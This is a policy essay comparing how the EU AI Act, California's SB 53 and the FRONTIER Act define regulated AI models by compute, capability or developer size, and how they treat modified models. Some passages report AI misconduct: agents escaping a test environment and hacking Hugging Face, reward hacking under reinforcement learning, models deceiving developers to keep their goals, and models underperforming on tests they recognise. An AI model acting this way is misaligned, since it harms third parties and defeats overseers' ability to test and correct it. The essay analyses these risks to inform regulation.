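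Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the results:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
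| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pre-training alone could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to pursue reward instead of the intended goal.

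This comparison is more direct evidence against a cap on loss than against a compute threshold. Loss excludes reinforcement learning by definition, whereas the European and American compute totals include it, so a law that counted all of o3's training might have ranked it correctly. The GPT-5 case is better evidence against compute because ranking by total training compute still gave the wrong order.

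Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many far fewer, and that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training, the stage that covers reinforcement learning.

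"Most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶ operations and that Opus 5.5 probably did too, but he thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fell below that. He had earlier estimated the first training run of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10²⁶ operations in an 8-bit format. After the disclosure, he revised several of his assumptions, including the format, the amount of data and the number of chips.

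His revision is relevant to the claim that compute is hard to hide. An outsider may be able to see that a company has tens of thousands of chips, but it is much harder to tell which model they trained, for how long and at what precision. Nesov follows these questions more closely than most officials could. A regulator with access to the developer's records can answer them, but one that relies on public estimates may wrongly treat a model as covered, or accept a developer's denial without being able to check it.

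### What a model below 10²⁶ escapes

American duties apply partly to frontier models and partly to frontier developers. California defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and the FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same words. One model above the compute threshold is enough, and a developer keeps the status even if it later builds more efficient models.

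National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists who owes which duty under SB 53. Readers can use that list and the definitions to work out how the law treats a new model trained with, for example, 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Duty under SB 53 | Developer has trained another model above 10²⁶ | Developer has never crossed 10²⁶ |
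|---|---|---|
| Publish a report before releasing the model | Lapses | Never arises |
| Report critical safety incidents involving the model | Lapses | Never arises |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use (large developers) | Lapses for this model | Never arises |
| Publish a safety framework (large developers) | Still binds, but need not cover this model | Never arises |
| Keep a channel for whistleblowers and tell staff their rights | Still binds | Never arises |

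The duty to assess internal use depends on whether the model is a frontier model, because the assessments, according to the California Legislature's summary, concern a developer's use of "its frontier models". The duty to report incidents also lapses without a frontier model, because the law defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents by reference to one.

The FRONTIER Act would have much the same effect. A large developer's safety framework would have to apply to "each frontier model", and the incidents the Act covers are events that happen to or through such a model. The developer would still have to publish the framework and pay a third party to audit compliance with it every year, but the framework might not mention the model most customers use.

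A developer can narrow this gap voluntarily by promising in its published framework to test smaller models. The bill would require a large developer to comply with its framework, so such a promise might become enforceable. That possibility gives a cautious company's promise some credibility, but it also gives careless companies a reason to promise little.

The third column is more worrying, because a new company that trained one very efficient model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under SB 53, even if its model were as capable as anything Anthropic sells. In the EU, the same model would be at six times the threshold, so its provider would have all the systemic-risk duties unless it rebutted the presumption. As long as the big developers also sell in Europe, their models remain regulated even if an American duty lapses.

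Some gaps in these laws are not caused by the compute line. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state considered the attack to be below SB 53's threshold for reporting, which is based on harm. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) explains that the law requires reports mainly of incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Lowering the compute line to 10²⁴ would therefore not have made the attack reportable.

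The compute line would matter more in such a case under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill treats loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The developer's duty to report a similar escape would then depend on whether the model's training compute had passed 10²⁶.

### Sixfold a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that improvements in algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. If that rate holds, developers will be able to train much more capable models each year while staying under a fixed compute threshold. The last column shows how many chips a developer would need for a 100-day run, assuming each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent utilisation.

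| Years later | Compute for the same ability | Chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

If training a model to have a certain ability first takes 10²⁶ operations, it takes fewer than the European threshold after about 15 months. After three years, a medium-sized company could rent a large enough cluster, and nobody would think to ask permission to use it.

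The rate is an average from past models and may not apply evenly, because some improvements work only in very large runs and a company that keeps its methods secret delays its rivals. Nesov's more modest guesses for one case are that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that the methods developed in 2026 reduce the compute needed by a factor of three. If so, a developer could now match the model with 10²⁶ operations.

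One defence of a fixed line is that the first company to reach a dangerous ability will usually need a huge training run, so the law will cover that company and give everyone else time to prepare. Kaplan's disclosure weakens this defence because some of the Claude models below 10²⁶ had advanced the frontier. The line can therefore miss the first company to reach an ability as well as those that follow.

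Gains in algorithmic efficiency also undermine plans for agreements between states. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal under which governments would monitor every cluster big enough to train a dangerous model, and could then let researchers publish improvements in algorithms. Each published improvement lowers the minimum size of cluster that governments need to monitor. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, inspectors who began with sites of 29,000 chips would have to find sites of 800 chips two years later.

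### Moving the threshold

Legislators have to lower a compute threshold to keep it at the same level of danger, but if they want it to cover only the leading models, they have to raise it when those models use more compute. The FRONTIER Act pursues the first aim, since the official in charge must try to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, but it only allows the official to raise the threshold.

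Sixfold gains each year amount to a factor of 36 over two years. If 10²⁶ is exactly right on the day the bill becomes law, models trained with 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations could be just as dangerous by the first review. One argument for the one-way power is that it protects small companies from an agency that wants to extend its reach, but the bill already protects them by reserving its framework and audit duties for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI over three years.

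Anthropic has instead proposed lowering the American threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵, for large developers. This would match the European threshold and cover a 6 × 10²⁵ model like the one described above, if its developer were large enough. At a rate of sixfold a year, however, the tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress.

If the threshold were cut sixfold every year, it would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²³ in less than four years, and 10²³ is the level at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose. The law would then cover thousands of developers, most of whose models would be harmless. Limiting a lower threshold to large developers would prevent that, but would miss a small company with an efficient and dangerous model. The definition would also then depend mostly on company size and very little on compute.

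The EU can change its compute threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three.

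The text is less clear about which way the threshold should move. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, while "the state of the art" is a reason to raise it, because ever more companies can afford 10²⁵ FLOP and fewer of their models match the best. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has assembled a pool of experts to advise on which models belong in the category. The European Commission has said that it may also use benchmarks in future for the separate question of whether a model is general-purpose, and that it is looking for other criteria that small firms could check easily.

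California is considering a different use of compute figures. On 16 November 2026, its Government Operations Agency published a report recommending mandatory safety standards for large developers (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The report's proposals would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Most of that work never counts towards any model's training total. But the next efficiency gains are likely to come from it, so the disclosures could warn officials that a training threshold is about to go out of date.

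## Defining the object by capability or by developer

Compute thresholds go out of date because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. A legislature can avoid this by defining regulated models by their abilities, or by regulating companies instead of models.

Formally, the AI Act relies on capability, since its 10²⁵ figure only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities. Article 51 calls for evaluating them with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, keeps this wording and lets the Commission supplement benchmarks by delegated act. But the Act itself does not specify a benchmark or a score.

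The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as "currently under review". In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update.

### From a test to a legal line

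Before a regulator can use a capability test, somebody must choose the tasks, specify how testers should draw out the model's best performance, set a cut-off and decide whose result counts. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, had 15 outside experts work on such questions between September 2024 and June 2025. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) works through all four steps but does not bind the Commission.

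For tasks, they suggest six public benchmarks. Four have checkable answers: academic multiple choice (MMLU-Pro), science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour (GPQA-diamond), hard competition mathematics (MATH-level-5) and short programming exercises (HumanEval). The other two test whether a model can work as an agent, one on repairing real software and the other on building machine-learning models. As a rule of thumb, no benchmark should cost more than $1,000 to run or take one skilled person more than three days.

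The testers would give the model no worked examples, let it reason step by step, and average three runs on most of the question sets. They would then combine the scores using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which a group of models differs most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this sum serves as a measure of general ability. With results from more than 30 models on the first four benchmarks, the weights are:

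| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

To get a model's score, the tester multiplies each result (as a fraction of full marks) by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

The cut-off is the score of a reference model that the authority picks. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an illustration. A model that gets 70, 45, 50 and 85 percent on the four benchmarks scores 0.87 and falls below the cut-off. If it answers eight more of the 198 GPQA-diamond questions correctly, raising that result from 45 to 49 percent, it scores 1.01 and counts as having high-impact capabilities.

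To save money, providers would start with MMLU-Pro alone and stop if the model scored below 65 percent. They would then run the science and mathematics questions, with cut-offs of 40 and 45 percent, and give the remaining tests only to models that passed. This is sensible for chatbots, but because one weak result ends the testing, a provider that wanted to avoid regulation would need its model to underperform on only one benchmark. A specialised biology model that cannot answer exam questions would be excluded at the first step, however dangerous it was.

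Providers could run the tests themselves from a published procedure. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the same methods, the regulator's figure would count. According to the European Commission, its AI Office, which supervises these models, has had the power to request access to a model for evaluations since August 2026. The office has also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have.

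*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to deciding whether a model is general-purpose. It proposes scoring the model in several domains, including logical reasoning, and combining the results into one measure of generality. This would quantify Article 3(63)'s "wide range of distinct tasks", for which training compute is a crude substitute.

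### Designation by the Commission

The other route into the EU's systemic-risk category is designation by the Commission, for which Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- the types of input and output
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
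- the number of registered end users

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that only one of these criteria concerns compute. The European Commission considers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents. The criteria on users cover a different danger from the rest, one that a capability score would not reveal. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* gives the example of bias, which becomes a systemic problem when very many people rely on the same model.

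*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the criteria to ESM3, a model that designs proteins. ESM3 took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold, but the paper argues that the Commission could designate it because of its unusual inputs and outputs and its leading position in its field. The annex supports this argument by listing biological sequences as an example of a relevant type of input or output. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and a protein model's range of tasks is probably too narrow to qualify. If so, the reference to biological sequences helps only with broader models that can also handle them.

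What the Commission must show is also disputed. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because Article 3(65) separately defines systemic risk as requiring, among other things, a significant impact on the EU market. On this reading, a benchmark score alone could never settle a case. Under Article 51, however, a model "shall be classified" as posing systemic risk if it meets either of the article's conditions, which suggests that no further proof is needed.

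The Commission may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. Recital 113, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* reproduces, describes the alerts as a way to bring overlooked models to the AI Office's attention. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it. A provider may ask for reassessment after six months if it gives new and detailed reasons.

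The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026. They have since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about every containment breach by the companies' models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Neither that report nor the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a designated model, so it remains unclear how much weight each criterion will carry.

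### A single index of ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic's Jared Kaplan used in his comparison with pretraining loss, is a candidate for a legal threshold because it combines many benchmarks without requiring every model to take all of them. It rests on the statistical method that Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets an ability A, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope s, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

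expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 130 should score about 12 percent, one with an ability of 140 should score 50 percent, and one with an ability of 150 should score about 88 percent. The method starts with real scores and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit them best.

Once every leading model gets nearly full marks on an old benchmark, Epoch can add a harder one. Models tested on both link the two, so new scores stay on the same scale. A law could therefore keep the same threshold for years while the benchmarks changed. On Anthropic's figures, a threshold of 145 would have covered OpenAI's o3 but not o1 or GPT-4.5.

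A legislature would have to choose between a fixed capability threshold and a relative one. The AI Act compares models with "the most advanced", so its threshold would have to move with the leading model's score, staying perhaps ten points below it. A fixed threshold would keep covering an older model that was still dangerous, but it would also cover more and more models that society had by then adapted to.

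The index has weaknesses as a legal instrument. Its compilers estimate model abilities and benchmark difficulties together, so new results for other models can change a model's score after its release. The law would have to freeze the index on the day of the test. It would also have to specify whose index counts, since Anthropic keeps its own internal version. General ability is also only loosely related to any particular danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own method, programming benchmarks would be useless for assessing abilities in biology.

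### Why capability is hard to measure

All these tests measure a model in a particular setup. For most of the best published results on MMLU-Pro, the tester showed the model 32 worked examples and kept the best of eight answers. Hobbhahn and colleagues would allow neither practice. They also would not require the best available software around the model in agent tests, because they only want to rank models, and a ranking is fair if weaker software holds every model back equally.

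A test for danger must give the model what an attacker would give it: whatever prompts and tools work, and as much thinking time as the attacker can afford. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, likened the effect of o1's reasoning method to a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. A law that relies on a capability test must set a budget for each answer, because a model may fall below the law's threshold at one dollar per answer and above it at a hundred.

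Benchmarks also stop distinguishing the best models as scores approach the ceiling. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. They thought HumanEval had plausibly stopped distinguishing leading models by May 2025 and MMLU-Pro was possibly close to saturation. Both are among the four benchmarks in their formula. Perfect marks on all four give a score of only 4.90, and strong models would have similar scores just below that.

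They recommend revising the benchmarks, cut-offs and procedures every six months. The Commission could hardly amend a delegated act that often, given the time that Parliament and the Council have to object. It would do better to set the method for choosing benchmarks in the delegated act and leave the current list to an expert group. Providers would lose some certainty, but they would not have to prepare for tests that no longer distinguish between models.

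A third problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite preliminary experiments in which models appeared to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, though researchers dispute whether this predicts behaviour in ordinary use. A model that can tell training from use might also be able to tell a test from use, and could do badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose statistical checks, whistleblower reports and repeat tests by the regulator, but these are meant to catch companies that cheat. A repeat test gives the same wrong result if the model recognises it too. Incidents in real use, like those the panel is asking OpenAI and Anthropic about, are harder for a model to distort, but they provide evidence only after the model has escaped.

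Concern for its reputation should discourage a company from underperforming on general benchmarks, since customers may take a low score in mathematics as a sign of a poor product. That concern doesn't discourage underperforming on tests for weapons or hacking abilities, where a low score is good publicity. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if duties begin only when a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

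Even an honest and thorough test comes late. Dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, and the company may already be using the model internally by the time testing finishes. The EU's duty to notify can arise earlier, before there is a finished model to test, so the authority has to rely on planned compute or the company's forecast.

### Regulating the company

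Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should not depend mainly on any property of a model. They think frontier AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers. American law approves drugs one at a time, because developing one takes years and its maker usually can't make a pill riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks and insurers largely as firms, because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

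Some risks also arise from combinations of models. A company might have a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test on its own, yet the two together could help someone make a weapon. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might be more dangerous than one large model, although each took little compute to train. A rule that applies to the company can require it to consider all its models together.

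Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending means the clause can cover a new company before it has trained anything. The clause defines advanced AI research by referring to diverse training data and a wide range of intellectual tasks, so it is vague in the same way as Article 3(63). The vagueness does less harm here because few companies would spend a billion dollars on something that was only arguably general-purpose AI.

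A company could try to evade regulation by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat businesses under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms.

They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to smaller developers, and admit they have no very good solution. If the cost of a given ability fell as fast as the compute it requires, sixfold a year, an ability that costs $1 billion today would cost about $28 million in two years. They suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure, and doubt that strict limits on possessing models would work for long without international coordination. A spending test is therefore a good way to monitor the leading developers, who will keep spending, but it would do little to contain an ability that others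 can copy.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act starts with the model and then sorts companies by their financial figures. It adds together the figures for a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, so a company can't lower its total by dividing it among subsidiaries. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it.

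| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual audit; register |
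| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Have a licensed outside body judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but objects to the word "and" in its definition of very large companies, which requires both spending and revenue. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before selling anything and still not count as very large. The middle tier has the same problem, so a company with $12 billion in spending and no revenue would be in the bottom tier, which requires neither a framework nor an audit.

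King would require a developer to meet only one of the two tests, revenue or spending. That would close the gap, but it could also cover companies whose revenue has nothing to do with AI. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales would become a very large frontier developer if it trained one model above 10²⁶ operations, even if it spent only $300 million on AI. Keeping only the spending test would be simpler. Spending is a better indicator of what a developer can build than revenue, which mainly indicates what it can afford to pay auditors. A company that has spent $10 billion can afford an auditor, so a separate revenue test is unnecessary.

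### Four invented cases

Suppose a laboratory has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI over three years, and releases a small model that matches the best on the market but took only 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a real example of a small model matching a larger one, OpenAI's o3-mini, which equalled the full-size o1 in mathematics and programming only a few months after o1's release.

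A new firm has spent $600 million of investors' money, earned $5 million and trained an equally good model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A non-profit has used donated chips to train a nearly as capable model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and is about to publish the model's weights. A small company has downloaded an older open model and spent $2 million training it further to find flaws in software. The table shows which of them each test would cover.

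| | High score on general benchmarks | Over $1 billion in AI spending a year | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory | Yes | Yes | Only if it has passed 10²⁶ with another model |
| New firm | Yes | No | No |
| Non-profit | Probably | No | No |
| Fine-tuning company | Probably not | No | No |

An entity rule is easiest to apply to a large laboratory that has built a small model, because the laboratory's size is known and its duties do not depend on how it built the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the framework required of the laboratory as a very large developer could still omit that model. Under a capability test, the law would cover the model itself.

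The capability column's entry for the new firm assumes that somebody has tested its model. But the law covers the firm only once somebody has a result, and until then the firm has no duty to test. Europe's compute presumption avoids this problem because it obliges the firm to notify the Commission. The FRONTIER Act would not cover the firm now, and would place it only in the bottom tier if its next model passed 10²⁶ operations.

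Spending and revenue are poor tests for the non-profit. A statute would have to specify whether donated chips count as spending and whether grants count as revenue, and the total might still be less than $1 billion. The EU's criteria on reach also work badly, because people who download weights from a public site need not register with the developer as users. The Commission could designate the model for its capabilities, and the AI Act's exemption for open-source models would then no longer apply. But to keep the weights from spreading, the Commission would have to act before they were published, and it would get no automatic warning because the model's compute is half the threshold.

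The fine-tuning company escapes every test in the table. Its extra training may have made the model much better at hacking while leaving the model's scores in science and mathematics unchanged or slightly lower. Only an evaluation of hacking ability would reveal this, and the company's size would not prompt a regulator to run one. A legislature that wants to cover such a company has to attach duties to the dangerous ability or to the act of modifying a model.

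### Combining the tests

Both the EU and the FRONTIER Act, an American bill, already combine criteria. A model can enter the EU's systemic-risk category by any one of several routes, whereas the FRONTIER Act places a developer in a tier only if it meets every condition for that tier. The EU's approach suits a law meant to avoid missing dangerous models, and the FRONTIER Act's approach suits a law meant to avoid burdening harmless companies.

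King would also count a foundation model below 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model if it scored high enough on any one of several benchmarks chosen and updated by the Commerce Department. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, goes further and wants Congress to have the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on the relevant capabilities. King's version is safer while the tests remain unreliable, because a bad benchmark could wrongly add a model but could not exempt one that the compute threshold already covers.

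Compute remains useful because a regulator can ask about it before training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that evaluations should not be the main trigger for pausing development because they cannot reveal unknown risks, but it would use them to adjust the compute threshold. For example, an authority could test a range of models each year, find the least compute that produced a given dangerous ability, and set the threshold a little below it. The one-way power in the FRONTIER Act would not let the authority lower the threshold if that amount had fallen.

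Hazard tests measure dangerous abilities that a general capability score leaves out. The Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes a "dual-trigger" scheme that combines capability triggers with benchmarks for specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A cheap general test could come first, so that weak models need not take the expensive hazard tests. Specialised models, such as those for protein design or hacking, should go straight to the hazard tests, because a low general score would exempt them before anyone had checked the relevant ability.

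A company-wide criterion adds duties that should not depend on any single model, such as vetting staff, protecting weights and letting employees report problems. It can also require a large developer to test its small models, so the developer would no longer benefit from leaving their capabilities unexamined.

Using several routes makes it harder for a developer to know whether the law applies to it. A company can count its spending and estimate its compute, but a small developer cannot easily tell that its model has matched the best in the world. Duties that depend on capability should therefore begin for a small developer only when an authority tells it so, as the EU does through designation. For open weights, the authority has to do this before release, so it needs an early signal, such as a short notification from anyone planning to publish a model above a much lower compute threshold.

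## When a changed model counts as a new one

A legislature must decide which changes to a model create new duties, and for whom, if the law is to cover a firm that makes an open model more dangerous by training it further. The rule must also be workable for developers, who update their own models continually and could not repeat every procedure each time.

### Eight kinds of change

| Change | Does it alter the weights? | Effect in practice |
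|---|---|---|
| Further training by the developer | Yes | Usually adds abilities; may change what the model refuses to do |
| Fine-tuning by another firm | Yes, or it adds an adapter | Fits the model to one field; may weaken its refusals |
| Distillation | It produces new weights in a smaller model | Passes on much of the large model's ability |
| Merging | Yes, by combining several models' weights | May combine abilities from different models |
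| New tools | No | Lets the model run code, search or operate other software |
| More computing power per answer | No | Improves results on hard problems |
| Altered safeguards | Only if someone retrains the model's refusals | Changes which requests get an answer |
| Release of weights | No | Lets anyone copy, modify and run the model without filters |

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, separates changes to a model from changes to the system around it. Changes to the model include fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation, pruning (deleting parts of the network) and unlearning (removing knowledge from it). Better prompts, tools and different ways of sampling the model's answers count as changes to the system, even though they may improve its performance. Storing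 the model in another file format, or running it on other chips with identical results, cannot change its behaviour.

Whether a model's weights have changed is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Quantising a model alters its weights throughout and probably makes it slightly less capable. Giving the same model a web browser and access to a company's accounts leaves the weights unchanged, but its errors can then cost money. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a general-purpose assistant that gains tools and the ability to plan. Once connected to a company's internal systems, the assistant might take part in high-risk work, such as judging job applicants, even though nobody had deployed it for that purpose.

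### One model for its own provider

The AI Act applies the concept of "substantial modification" only to high-risk AI systems. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the assessment the system passed before sale, and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. As CERRE points out, general-purpose systems usually have no earlier assessment to serve as a baseline. The models inside them have no intended purpose either.

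The European Commission therefore wrote separate rules for models in its guidelines. A company's changes to its own model hardly ever produce a new one, because the guidelines treat everything the company does to the model after starting the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

In exchange, the provider's duties never lapse. It must keep the model's documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must assess that risk continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. A provider that adds a dangerous ability in post-training must therefore address it even though the model is not legally new. This suits a product that changes in many small steps, because a company gains little by presenting a major change as a minor update.

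The rule is less clear about when a company has begun a second large pre-training run. A company that trains last year's model on ten trillion more tokens of general text could call the work further development or a fresh start. A merged model may come from two large runs and so have two starting points. A model released before the Act's duties began in August 2025 seems to keep its original release date however much its maker later improves it.

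An update can also make a product built on a model legally new, even if the model itself still counts as the same one. CERRE gives the example of a retailer's hiring tool whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. This may be a substantial modification of the tool, depending on what the vendor anticipated in its original assessment. The vendor therefore has a reason to describe likely changes broadly in that assessment.

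### A third of the original compute

When someone other than the original provider changes a model, the European Commission regards this "downstream modifier" as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

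For an original trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the line is 4 × 10²⁴. Suppose that this model has 100 billion parameters, and that a law firm's supplier fine-tunes all of them on a billion tokens of contracts and judgments. By the usual formula, that takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

which is about one 6,700th of the line. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for large training runs, the fine-tuning would cost about $830, while a modification that reached the line would cost about $5.6 million. Very few firms that adapt a model for their own field will come near it.

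Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission applies a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model. The fixed thresholds can be much stricter than the main test. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP for a modifier who knows this, but only a thirtieth of that for one who can neither know nor estimate it.

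When a modifier becomes a provider, its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, describes and supports a second trigger that appeared in an earlier draft. A firm would also have become a provider if its own compute, added to the original's, first took the total past 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's July 2025 text sets out no such trigger for modifiers. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total exceeds 10²⁵, but the second company does not become a provider because its addition is only 22 percent of the original. The first company is not responsible for what the second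 one did, and apparently nobody has to notify the Commission. Several firms could also split a large modification, each staying below a third of the original compute.

### Why the Commission set the line high

The Commission did not want every firm that adjusts a model to become a provider. It relied on the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" meant to alter its performance, purpose or type. It expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to change the model significantly. A modification that large has probably also used a lot of data, so it makes sense for the modifier to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its data sources. The original provider of a model with systemic risk also cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect that risk.

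The European Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the threshold. It calls the test mainly forward-looking and expects more firms to become providers as they use more compute to modify models.

It chose a proportion instead of a fixed amount so as to treat large and small models alike. Training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed line would affect modifiers of large models first. Write N for the number of parameters, D for the tokens in the original training and d for those in the modification. The modifier crosses the line when

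6 × N × d > ⅓ × 6 × N × D, which simplifies to d > D ÷ 3.

The model's size cancels out, as the Commission intended, but the amount of original training data still affects the result. The 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's annex was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so a modifier would reach a third of its original compute after training it on another 1.1 trillion tokens. The annex's 600-million-parameter model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier would reach a third only after another 12 trillion. The test therefore treats models alike only if they were trained on similar amounts of data, and it is most lenient for small models with very long training runs.

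### Cheap changes with large effects

The Commission's reasons concern how much of the model's behaviour and data comes from the modifier. They are good reasons for deciding who should write the documentation, but they do not show that smaller modifications are safe. Fine-tuning that uses little compute can weaken safeguards such as refusals, which exposes abilities the model already had. The compute used for a modification is therefore a poor measure of the danger it adds. Merging is even harder to address with the one-third test, since combining the weights of existing models takes almost no training.

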